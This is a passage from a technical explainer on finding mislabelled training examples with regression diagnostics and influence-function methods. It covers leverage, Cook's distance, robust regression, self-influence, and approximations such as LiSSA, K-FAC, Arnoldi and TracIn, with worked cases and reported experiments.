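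An influential example is not necessarily mislabelled. Cook's distance suits an analyst who wants to start by checking the examples the conclusions depend on most, because an error there would do the most damage. Someone who wants to find as many wrong labels as possible has less reason to weight the residual by leverage, particularly when errors are random and so fall mostly on ordinary inputs.

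Noise also makes the studentized residual less reliable, especially at high leverage. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an error of five units has an expected studentized residual of 5√(1 − h). This is 4.5 at x = 4, where the error would stand out. At x = 10 it is only 1.4, and correct responses often deviate that much. Because x = 10 has so few neighbours, the data contain little evidence about what the response there should be.

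### Masking and swamping

Deleting one example at a time also fails when errors come in groups. Suppose Case B has a second example at x = 10, also with the wrong response 5. Deleting either one barely moves the line, because the other still pulls it down. The leave-one-out residual of each error shrinks from −5 to −0.4, and its entry in the Cook's column drops from 23 to 0.08. The studentized residual is now largest at x = 4 and Cook's distance is largest at x = 1, though both responses are correct. The errors mask each other. They also pull the line away from correct examples, so the scores flag those examples, which statisticians call swamping.

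Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published an artificial dataset in 1984 that shows both effects on a larger scale. Its 75 examples, listed in SAS's *Robust Regression Examples*, each have three inputs and a response. In 61 of them, the inputs lie between 0 and 3.4 and the responses are near 0. Examples 1 to 10 have inputs of roughly 10, 20 and 30, and their responses, near 10, break the pattern. Examples 11 to 14 have slightly more extreme inputs, but their responses are near 0 and fit the pattern.

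Leverage misses all ten bad examples. Only examples 12, 13 and 14 exceed the usual cut-off of 2p/n, which is 0.107 here, and all three are good. The bad examples lie close together and mask one another, so none has a leverage above 0.09. The studentized residuals from a least-squares fit also miss the bad examples, exceeding 2.5 in absolute value only at examples 11 to 14, the four good ones. No bad example gets beyond about 2.1. The ten bad responses have pulled the fitted surface up towards themselves and left the four good ones far below it.

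Robust regression avoids the problem by fitting the majority of the data first and measuring every example against that fit. Least median of squares, for instance, minimises the median squared residual instead of the sum, so nearly half the responses can be arbitrarily wrong without ruining the fit. A related method treats the inputs similarly. It finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains about half of them, then measures distances from its centre in units of its spread. Bad example 2 has an ordinary Mahalanobis distance of 1.86, less than the 2.15 of the unremarkable example 16, but its robust distance is 30.3, against 2.2 for example 16. All 14 outlying inputs have robust distances above 29, and no other example exceeds the cut-off of 3.06. Among the 14 outliers, the robust residuals are large for the ten bad examples and small for the four good ones.

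This success required a search that grows quickly with the number of parameters. To find the ellipsoid, SAS searched all 1,215,450 subsets of four examples. A complete search is impractical for larger problems, so programs try random subsets and rely on at least one being free of errors. For a model with 513 parameters and 10% label noise, a random subset of 513 examples has about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of being free of errors.

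A remedy that takes less computation is to delete the most influential example, refit, and repeat. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested this greedy method on the related problem of finding a small group of examples whose removal reverses the sign of a regression slope. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 points along a line with slope −1 and added a cluster of 10 distant points, which changed the fitted slope to 0.52. When they scored each point separately and removed the top ten, some came from the cluster and some from the bulk, and the slope stayed positive. Greedy deletion removed exactly the ten outliers, and the slope became −0.99.

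The greedy method was the only one to pass all of their tests, but it can still make mistakes. With the two errors at x = 10, its first step would delete a correct example, whether it used Cook's distance or the studentized residual.

Huang and colleagues also show why the factor 1/(1 − h) matters. When they added a single point at x = y = 1,000,000 to 1,000 ordinary points with slope −1, the fitted slope changed to nearly +1. The exact deletion formula found this point, but a first-order approximation of the effect of deletion, which omits the factor, missed it because the point's residual was close to zero.

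### Logistic regression

Labels are usually classes, and the standard linear model for two classes is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability πᵢ that the label is 1. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended the regression scores to this model. The usual fitting algorithm solves a series of weighted least-squares problems, and at the final step example i has the weight vᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Treating that last problem as an ordinary regression gives the leverage

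hᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) × xᵢᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ,

where V is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The residual becomes the Pearson residual, χᵢ = (yᵢ − πᵢ)/√(πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)), which divides the error by the standard deviation of a label that equals 1 with probability πᵢ. The counterpart of Cook's distance is

Cᵢ = χᵢ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)².

This uses a single step of the fitting algorithm to approximate the effect of deletion, since the exact effect would require a full refit. A variant, C̄ᵢ, does not square the 1 − hᵢ in the denominator. Pregibon described the diagnostics as essentially "free for the asking", because they reuse quantities the fit has already produced.

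Leverage now depends on the fitted probability as well as the input. The weight is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so an example with a very unusual input can have almost no leverage if the model classifies it confidently. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that leverage is a poor guide to how distant an input is when the probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. The University of Vermont's *Diagnostics for Logistic Regression* recommends using the second factor of hᵢ, without the weight, to find unusual inputs. The fitted probabilities also depend on the recorded labels, so the proof that leverage has an expected AUROC of 0.5 under random errors does not apply exactly.

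Newsom (2025), in *Diagnostics*, cautions that the influence measures are affected too, since they are functions of leverage. For C the effect is smaller than it may appear. The weight in hᵢ cancels the one in the denominator of χᵢ², which leaves

χᵢ²hᵢ = (yᵢ − πᵢ)² × xᵢᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ.

A confident disagreement between the model and the label raises C even though it lowers the leverage. Suppose two mislabelled examples have equally unusual inputs, and the model gives the true class a probability of 50% for one and 99% for the other. The second has about a twenty-fifth of the leverage of the first, but its squared error is 0.98 instead of 0.25. If both leverages are small, its C is about four times as high.

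### Influence sketching on two million files

Pregibon illustrated the method with 39 observations from an experiment on how breathing affects blood vessels in the skin, an example that SAS reproduces. *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to 2,342,274 Windows programs at the security company Cylance. Each program had 98,450 features and a label, "clean" or "malicious", from software that looks for known signatures of malware. Such software rarely flags a clean program but often misses new malware, so most wrong labels should be malicious programs labelled clean.

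With 98,450 features, the matrix XᵀVX has 9.7 billion entries, and inverting it is impractical. The researchers used a random projection, which replaced the features with 5,000 random combinations, each adding and subtracting about 314 randomly chosen features. This reduced the matrix to 25 million entries. The projection works because the hat matrix depends only on the set of fitted values that the features can produce, and enough random combinations can produce nearly the same set. The researchers then computed C̄ from the projected features as the score. Scoring all the programs took about an hour and a half on a machine with 32 parallel workers, and the scores from two independent projections had a correlation of 0.9995.

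To check that high scores indicate real influence, the researchers deleted about 10% of the training programs, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on 562,066 others. They used a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many parameters to zero. (The theory behind the score does not cover this penalty, and they applied it anyway.)

| Training programs deleted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
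| None | 99.47% |
| 230,000 at random | 99.45% |
| 230,000 with the highest scores | 90.24% |

The score clearly finds programs that the model depends on. The result gives little evidence about whether their labels are wrong, and if anything it suggests that most of the deleted labels were useful. Some of the drop could come from the test labels, which contain the same kinds of error, so a model trained on cleaner data would be marked wrong for disagreeing with those errors. But the researchers do not believe that all the influential programs are mislabelled, and Case A shows how a correct example can rank highest.

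Three pieces of evidence suggest that high scores go with wrong labels. First, the model classified 0.58% of the 23,000 most influential programs as malicious despite a "clean" training label, compared with 0.098% of the rest. It never classified a program labelled malicious as clean. Malware mislabelled as clean would produce this pattern.

The second uses the reputation of software vendors, which was available for 150,751 programs labelled clean. Highly trusted vendors, such as Microsoft, had made only 5.3% of the most influential 0.1% of these programs, compared with 21% of the next 0.1% and 31% of the rest. The score separated trusted from untrusted programs better than the squared residual did. However, reputation is only a stand-in for a correct label. Programs from obscure vendors may be more unusual, in which case leverage would raise their scores even if every label were right.

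The most direct evidence comes from a manual inspection of the ten most influential programs whose labels disagreed with the model's predictions. All ten were labelled "clean", but eight were suspicious or malicious. These included a bulk mailer that sends spam through a network of hijacked computers and a video editor infected with a worm that several commercial scanners had missed. Others were less clear-cut, such as software for monitoring employees. The two legitimate programs were an installer for encryption software and a printer driver. Eight out of ten is a high yield, but the inspectors did not check a matching set of low-influence programs whose labels also disagreed with the predictions. The inspection therefore does not show whether leverage improved the yield over disagreement alone.

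## Self-influence: an example's effect on its own loss

Cook's distance and Pregibon's version of it rely on formulas for particular models. Influence functions give a similar measure for any model with a smooth loss. They come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if a training example were given slightly more weight. Self-influence is the estimated change in that example's own loss.

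### From extra weight to a score

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss of example i when the model has parameters θ. Training minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ), and the gradient of R is zero at the minimum θ̂.

Now add ε times the loss of example i to R. The minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where the gradient of the new total is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 the first term contributes H × dθ/dε, where H now stands for the Hessian of the training loss instead of the hat matrix. The second term contributes the gradient of example i, gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Hence

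H × dθ/dε + gᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

The extra weight moves the parameters against the example's gradient, and H⁻¹ makes the movement larger where the training loss curves gently.

By the chain rule, the loss of any example j changes at the rate gⱼᵀ × dθ/dε = −gⱼᵀH⁻¹gᵢ as the weight of example i grows. Koh and Liang mostly take j from a test set, to find the training examples responsible for a prediction. Setting j = i gives the rate for example i's own loss, −gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ. This rate is never positive at a proper minimum, because more weight makes the model fit the example better. Self-influence is this rate without the minus sign, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

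Deleting an example means setting ε = −1/n. The estimated rise in its loss is therefore gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n.

Papers differ in the sign and scale they give self-influence. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, as does *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so their most self-influential examples have the most negative values and have to be ranked by absolute value. Mucsányi and colleagues drop it so that helpful examples get positive scores. All three use the Hessian of the average loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the Hessian of the summed loss, which is n times as large, so that gᵀH⁻¹g directly estimates how much an example's loss rises after it is deleted. None of these choices changes the ranking by absolute value. The numbers below use the positive sign and the summed loss.

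### What the derivation assumes

The derivation starts from a zero gradient, so it assumes that training has reached a minimum. If training stops early, more training would move the parameters anyway, and the formula ignores that movement.

It also assumes that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning the training loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. If it curves downwards in some direction, H may still have an inverse, but self-influence can be negative. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H, as ridge leverage does to XᵀX. Neural networks routinely violate both assumptions, so scores for them rely on approximations.

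The last assumption is that the change in an example's weight is small. Deleting the example changes its weight by only 1/n, but even that is a large change if the example has high leverage.

### Squared loss: leverage times the squared residual

In linear regression, let the loss of example i be ½rᵢ². Its gradient is −rᵢxᵢ, and the Hessian of the summed loss is XᵀX. Self-influence is then

gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ = rᵢ² × xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢ.

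In linear regression with loss ½rᵢ², an example's self-influence is its leverage hᵢ multiplied by its squared residual rᵢ². Defining the loss as rᵢ² instead doubles every score, and adding a ridge penalty replaces hᵢ with the ridge leverage.

An example's self-influence depends on its leverage and the square of its residual. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove that an example's influence on a prediction equals its residual times the sensitivity of that prediction to the example's training response, including for logistic and Poisson losses. In linear regression, these sensitivities are the entries of the hat matrix, so an example changes its own prediction by an amount proportional to hᵢrᵢ. Its loss changes by that amount times rᵢ, which is why the residual is squared. An example that the model fits exactly has zero self-influence,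 however high its leverage.

The self-influence formula is close to Cook's distance. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) uses Cook's distance without the divisor ps², as r²h/(1 − h)². Self-influence does not divide by (1 − h)², so it finds different errors.

### The two cases again

The one wrong response is at x = 4 in Case A and at x = 10 in Case B. The table compares each example's self-influence with the actual rise in its loss after deleting it and refitting the line.

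| x | Leverage | Case A: self-influence | Case A: actual rise | Case B: self-influence | Case B: actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.243 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | **3.20** (wrong) | **4.50** | 0.200 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 77.6 | **0.147** (wrong) | **12.4** |

Self-influence ranks the error first in Case A, well ahead of the correct example at x = 10. In Case B, it ranks the error third, behind the correct examples at x = 1 and x = 4, and its AUROC is only 0.5.

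The error in Case B has pulled the line so close that its residual is only −0.4, and squaring makes that smaller still. In general, if one response is wrong by δ and the others fit perfectly, the error's residual is (1 − h)δ and its self-influence is

h(1 − h)²δ².

For an error of a given size in the response, self-influence grows with leverage up to h = 1/3, then falls to zero at h = 1, where the model reproduces the wrong response exactly. In large datasets nearly all leverages are far below 1/3, so errors on unusual inputs score higher. An error at a leverage of 0.01 scores almost ten times as high as an equally large error at 0.001.

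A single error in otherwise perfect data always ranks first if the sum of its leverage and that of every other example, taken one at a time, is less than 1. The error shifts the residual of a correct example j by hᵢⱼδ. The squares in row i of the hat matrix sum to hᵢ, so hᵢⱼ² is at most hᵢ(1 − hᵢ). The correct example therefore scores at most hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)hⱼδ², which is below the error's score whenever hⱼ < 1 − hᵢ. Ordinary datasets with many more examples than parameters usually meet this condition, but they also contain noise and more than one error.

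### Why the estimate falls short of deletion

Deleting the example at x = 10 in Case A raises its loss by 77.6, but self-influence predicts a rise of only 0.92. Geertsema and Geertsema point out that, to first order, deleting an example is the same as moving its response onto its fitted value, a distance of r. True deletion is equivalent to moving the response by the leave-one-out residual, r/(1 − h), which is 12.5 times as far here. The estimate omits the extra distance because it keeps the Hessian fixed, although deletion also removes the example's own contribution to the curvature.

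Rubinstein and Hopkins restore the factor 1/(1 − h) for a wider class of models, including logistic regression, where h is Pregibon's leverage. To test the correction, they deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, and retrained a logistic regression each time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the deletions, and the corrected estimates were close to the actual effect. When they added a photograph of a car labelled "truck" to a training set, the ordinary estimate also understated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that photograph.

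The size of the gap depends on the number of parameters per example. One of Rubinstein and Hopkins's datasets has 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, so the average leverage is at most about 0.013 and the correction is around 1%. Another has 4,137 emails with 3,294 features each, so the average leverage can be as high as 0.80, where the correction is a factor of 5. Regularisation lowers these figures. The ordinary estimates got worse as they trained on fewer film reviews, but strong regularisation made the estimates accurate on a set of dog and fish images.

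Unequal leverages can also change the ranking. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a regression in which the influence estimate ranks one point first, but deleting a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction more.

However, a better estimate of the effect of deletion is not necessarily better at detecting errors. The actual rise in loss is largest at x = 10 in both cases, so ranking by it finds the error only in Case B, while ranking by self-influence finds it only in Case A.

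### The same two factors in classification

A classifier's label enters self-influence through the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output. Take a softmax classifier on fixed features, such as the last-layer outputs of a network that no longer changes. Each example has a feature vector φ and each class k has a weight vector wₖ. The softmax function turns the outputs wₖᵀφ into probabilities pₖ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With the cross-entropy loss, the error signal for class k is

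eₖ = pₖ − yₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to wₖ is eₖφ, the error signal times the feature vector. Li and colleagues use the same factorization in the linear layers of deep networks, where a layer's input takes the place of φ.

The squared length of the whole gradient is ‖e‖²‖φ‖², so the label and the features contribute separate factors. Suppose the model assigns an image probabilities of 90% for "frog", 2% for "cat" and 1% for each of eight other classes. ‖e‖² is 0.011 if the recorded label is "frog" and 1.77, about 160 times as large, if it is "cat". ‖φ‖² is the same in both cases.

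Self-influence also involves the Hessian. For classes k and l, its block is Σⱼ (Sⱼ)ₖₗ φⱼφⱼᵀ, where Sⱼ = diag(pⱼ) − pⱼpⱼᵀ depends on the predicted probabilities of example j. If this matrix were the same S for every example, self-influence would split exactly into

(eᵀS⁻¹e) × φᵀ(Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹φ,

an error factor times the leverage of the features. (The inverse of S exists once one class's weights are fixed at zero, since only differences between outputs matter.) Real predictions differ between examples, so with three or more classes the split is approximate.

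In two-class logistic regression, an example's self-influence is exactly χᵢ²hᵢ, which equals the squared error (yᵢ − πᵢ)² times xᵢᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ. This product is also the numerator of Pregibon's counterpart of Cook's distance.

Both factors matter. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed each training image's influence on a test image. When they left out the factor that depends on the training loss, many images with almost no influence appeared highly influential.

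When the model gives the recorded label a very low probability, the error factor in self-influence barely changes as that probability falls further, but the loss keeps growing. If the probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared error only rises from 0.98 to 0.9998. Self-influence therefore ranks such examples almost entirely by how unusual their inputs are, whereas the loss ranks them by the model's confidence.

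### Why wrong labels should score high

The usual argument for using self-influence to detect label errors is that other examples do little to help the model learn a wrong label. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a mislabelled example as typically "one of its kind": no other example lowers its loss, so the model has to learn its label from that example alone. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* similarly treats it as an outlier in its assigned class, and *f-INE* (2025) attributes its high score to the way it reduces the loss on its own wrong label. By contrast, if one correctly labelled frog photograph is removed from the training set, the model can still learn to predict "frog" from thousands of others.

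In the formula, this support appears in the Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. If many examples constrain the model in the direction of g, the training loss curves steeply in that direction and self-influence is low.

A small model makes the argument concrete. Suppose N images are so alike that they share a single feature, which no other image has, and each carries one of two labels. Logistic regression without a penalty then predicts each label with a probability equal to its share s of the N images. An image whose label has share s has a squared error of (1 − s)², and XᵀVX is Ns(1 − s). Its self-influence is therefore

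(1 − s) / (Ns).

For a group of 100 images this gives:

| Wrong labels in the group | Self-influence of each wrong label | Self-influence of each right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.0067 | 0.015 |

A single wrong label scores almost 10,000 times as high as the correct labels around it. Extending this result to a whole dataset requires several premises, each of which can fail.

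The premise that **correct labels have support** fails for unusual inputs that are correctly labelled. In a group of three images, one of them mislabelled, each correct label scores 0.17, which is higher than the score of any of the ten wrong labels in the table's second row. In Case A, the correct example at x = 10 scores higher than the other three correct examples, even though all four have the same residual. The cockpit photograph labelled "airplane" could get a high score for the same reason.

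Using self-influence to find wrong labels assumes that no other examples support them. Duplicated errors break this assumption because each copy supports the others. Going from one wrong label to ten reduces the score of each by a factor of 11, from 0.99 to 0.09, while the loss only halves, from 4.6 to 2.3. The effect can be even stronger in regression. Hu and colleagues prove that when an example has c identical copies, each with leverage h, deleting all of them changes a prediction c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as deleting one. With a second wrong response at x = 10 in Case B, this ratio is 25, and the self-influence of each error drops from 0.147 to 0.021, below that of three of the four correct examples.

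If annotators make a systematic error, such as calling most leopards in a certain pose "jaguar", the wrong label becomes the majority among those images, as in the table's last row, and the correct labels get the higher scores. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore limit the argument to training sets with many correct labels, few wrong ones and no systematic mislabelling.

**A label without support doesn't always get a high score.** The error in Case B has no support, yet two correct examples score higher because the fitted line has moved towards the error. Similarly, when a flexible network learns to predict a wrong label, the error signal can shrink, which lowers the score.

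### The spam experiment

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on label errors that largely fit the argument for it. They trained a logistic regression on 4,147 emails from the Enron1 collection to separate spam from legitimate messages. Its features recorded which words an email contained, but not their order. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, about 415, and simulated a person working down a ranked list of the emails and correcting every flipped label they reached.

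They compared three orders of inspection: highest self-influence first, highest training loss first, and random. At each stage they recorded the share of flipped labels found and the model's accuracy on 1,035 other emails. They ran the experiment 40 times with different flips. Self-influence outperformed both alternatives, but the researchers published only curves, without exact detection rates.

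Comparing self-influence with loss shows what leverage contributes. In two-class logistic regression, the loss increases with the size of the error yᵢ − πᵢ, so ranking by loss is the same as ranking by the size of the error. Self-influence adds only the factor xᵢᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ, which measures how unusual the email is. Unusualness alone cannot find random flips, so it must have helped in combination with the error. A plausible reason is that, as in Case B, a flipped email with rare words pulls the model towards its wrong label, which lowers its loss, and multiplying by leverage partly makes up for this. Koh and Liang did not include a studentized residual, which corrects for this pull directly, so their experiment does not show which correction works better.

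Random flips also rarely produce groups of similar emails with the same wrong label. Real labelling errors can be more systematic, for instance when many users mark as spam a newsletter they once signed up for. Each of these mislabelled emails would push the model toward the same wrong label on the others. The experiment did not test errors of this kind.

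## Computing self-influence in deep networks

A computer can evaluate gᵀH⁻¹g exactly for a small logistic regression but not for a deep network, so researchers approximate it. What each approximation leaves out affects which examples it ranks highest.

### Why the exact formula fails

According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. Its Hessian would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and fill nearly 500 terabytes, and inverting it would take about 10²¹ operations.

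The Hessian may also have no inverse. *GEX* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2023) proves that if a network with p parameters and K outputs fits all n training examples perfectly under squared loss, the training loss is flat in at least p − nK directions. For ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is more than 10 million of the 11 million directions.

Finally, training rarely ends at a minimum of the loss. People usually stop after a fixed number of passes through the data, or when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image classifier with 300 million parameters and found that it had settled at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. Among the 100 curvatures with the largest absolute values, negative ones made up 7% of the total absolute value.

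The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is based on a linear approximation of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* explains that G never has negative curvature, so it is always invertible once damped. But G is as large as H. A cruder shortcut is to freeze every layer except the last. In a ten-class ResNet-18 this leaves 5,130 parameters, few enough for an exact calculation, but the score then ignores how the example shaped the other layers.

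### LiSSA

The score needs the vector H⁻¹g, not the whole inverse. A computer can multiply the Hessian by any vector in about the time of a gradient calculation, without ever writing the Hessian down. The LiSSA algorithm uses such products to approach H⁻¹g step by step. It starts from r₀ = g and repeats

rⱼ = g + (I − H)rⱼ₋₁,

each time estimating H from a small random sample of the training data. If r stops changing, then Hr = g, so r = H⁻¹g.

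With one parameter, a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and converges to the correct value, 2. With a curvature of 0.01, the correct value is 100, but the estimate has only reached 64 after 100 steps. LiSSA therefore underestimates the contribution of nearly flat directions unless it runs for a long time. If the curvature is negative, the estimate grows without limit, so networks need damping here too.

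To explain a single prediction, Koh and Liang compute one inverse product and reuse it for every training example. Self-influence requires a separate inverse product for each example, computed from that example's own gradient. Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps to compute one inverse product. Doing this for each of 50,000 images would take 2.5 billion Hessian products.

### Curvature layer by layer

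K-FAC avoids the iteration by assuming a simple structure for G. It ignores interactions between layers and assumes that, within a layer, the inputs are unrelated to the gradients at the outputs. Let a be an example's input to a fully connected layer and e the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC needs only two small matrices for the layer. A is the average of aaᵀ over the training set, and Y is the average of eeᵀ when e is computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a curvature block of 69 billion entries, while A and Y together have about 524,000.

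The example's gradient for the layer is the product of e and a, so without damping its self-influence there becomes

(aᵀA⁻¹a) × (eᵀY⁻¹e).

The factor aᵀA⁻¹a is n times the leverage of the layer's input. K-FAC thus extends the split between leverage and error from linear models to every fully connected layer of a network. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by keeping its directions but re-estimating the curvature along each one. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, EK-FAC should be more accurate than LiSSA for large models.

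### Arnoldi projection

Schioppa and colleagues instead keep only the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. Their method, Arnoldi iteration, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, typically 200 times, and extracts the R strongest curvatures λₖ and their directions uₖ from the results. The score is

Σₖ (uₖᵀg)² / λₖ, for k from 1 to R.

The search for directions happens once and took 15 hours for the network with 300 million parameters. Each example then needs only R numbers, where R is often between 10 and 100.

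The weakness of this method is that the projection discards the weakly curved directions, which exact self-influence weights most heavily because it divides by λₖ. Kim and colleagues tried a similar truncation on a toy dataset of 70 points, ten of which were surrounded by points of the other class. A damped Hessian with all directions separated these ten from the rest with an AUROC of 0.995. Keeping only the top 50 directions reduced the AUROC to 0.723.

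Schioppa and colleagues justify the truncation by arguing that small curvatures are hard to estimate. Noise in the Hessian affects the score in proportion to 1/λₖ², so a small error in the curvature of a nearly flat direction can dominate the result. In a test on a 3,000-parameter network, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the Arnoldi score with enough directions found wrong labels better than the exact formula did.

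### Representer values

A method from 2018, representer point selection, attributes the last layer's outputs to individual training examples. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, describe how it retrains the last layer with a penalty λ‖W‖² on its weights W. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss cancels the gradient of the penalty:

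(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢφᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0, so W = Σᵢ αᵢφᵢᵀ with αᵢ = −eᵢ/(2λn).

The weights are therefore a sum of contributions from the training examples, and the representer value αᵢ gives the size of example i's contribution. To look for wrong labels, one ranks the examples by the absolute value of an entry of αᵢ.

For the recorded class, that entry is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability of the label, so ranking examples by it gives the same order as ranking them by the retrained model's loss. The representer value leaves out the features φᵢ, so it does not measure how unusual the input is. Computing it also requires training the last layer to convergence, which Garima and colleagues found complex and memory-intensive.

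### The gradient norm

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces self-influence to gᵀg = ‖g‖², the squared length of the example's gradient, which takes one gradient calculation per example. Multiplying the gradient by a random matrix with d rows saves memory, and the squared length of the result equals ‖g‖² on average. The relative error is about √(2/d), or 45% for ten rows and 14% for a hundred.

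The support an example gets from others affects its gradient norm only through the model's predictions. The gradient norm also depends on arbitrary scales. In a linear model, doubling one feature and halving its weights changes the gradient norm but leaves every prediction and the exact self-influence unchanged.

Ignoring support is not always a disadvantage. In the earlier example, each group of near-identical images shares one feature. If that feature equals 1, the squared gradient norm of an image is its squared error, (1 − s)², where s is the fraction of its group that has the same label.

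| Image | Exact self-influence | Squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| The only wrong label among 100 images | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One of 10 identical wrong labels among 100 images | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| A right label in a group of 3 with one wrong | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The gradient norm ranks all the errors first, whereas exact self-influence puts the rare but correctly labelled image above the repeated errors.

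### TracIn

Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, adds up gradient norms over the course of training. In plain gradient descent, a step of size η on an example moves the parameters by −ηg, which lowers the example's own loss by about η‖g‖². If we sum this over all the steps that use the example, we get the total reduction in its loss that it caused itself. Training thousands of steps makes this expensive, so in practice TracIn uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

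TracIn self-influence = Σₜ ηₜ‖gₜ‖²,

where gₜ is the example's gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the step size at that stage. Garima and colleagues got similar results when they gave all checkpoints equal weight.

TracIn does not use a Hessian or require the model to be at a minimum of the loss. It requires one gradient calculation per example at each checkpoint, and many public models are released with only the final checkpoint. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most networks are trained with optimisers that rescale or accumulate gradients. It also ignores how later training steps change the effect of earlier ones.

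Garima and colleagues advise against computing self-influence from very early checkpoints, when the loss fluctuates, and against relying on the last one, when most gradients are tiny. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint after 30 passes through the data, and more of the mislabelled trucks with the one after 150 passes. They attribute this to the network learning different classes at different times.

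For that experiment, they first trained a network on correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that this network scored highest. These errors are plausible confusions, like those in pairwise noise, so they are harder to find than random flips. They then trained a ResNet-56 on the altered data and computed all scores from its last layer. TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of its ranking, a precision of at least 40%. Representer values and influence functions with an exact last-layer Hessian each found less than 50%.

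The comparison favoured TracIn in one respect, because TracIn used nine checkpoints while the other two methods used only the finished network. That network predicted 99.6% of the recorded labels, including at least 96% of the wrong ones. A reviewer suggested that influence functions might also benefit from several checkpoints, and Garima and colleagues agreed in their *Author Response* that this was possible. They also wrote that they expected any self-influence score to perform poorly when more than about 30% of labels are wrong.

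TracIn also did better on MNIST with the same kind of noise. The MNIST network predicted only 89.9% of the recorded labels, about as many as it would if it had learned the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. TracIn's advantage therefore does not depend on the final model having learned the errors.

### The estimators side by side

In 2022, Schioppa and colleagues compared most of these methods in one experiment. They took a tenth of MNIST, randomly relabelled 20% of the training images and trained a network with 800,000 parameters for ten passes through the data.

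| Score | Scoring time (seconds) | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 0.2 | 0.950 | 0.840 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9 | 0.982 | 0.929 |
| Gradient norm | 5 | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Gradient norm, 10 random projections | 0.2 | 0.972 | 0.877 |
| Gradient norm, 100 random projections | 1.9 | 0.986 | 0.939 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 | 0.997 | 0.987 |

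The Arnoldi times exclude the roughly six minutes needed to find the directions. The gradient norm, which ignores the Hessian, came within 0.002 of LiSSA's AUROC in a thousandth of the time. One likely reason for the small gap is that ten steps of LiSSA can multiply a component of the gradient by at most 11, and they multiply components in all nearly flat directions by about that much. If most of the gradient lies in such directions, the result is close to a rescaled gradient norm. Running 100 steps, on a tenth of the parameters to save time, did not improve detection.

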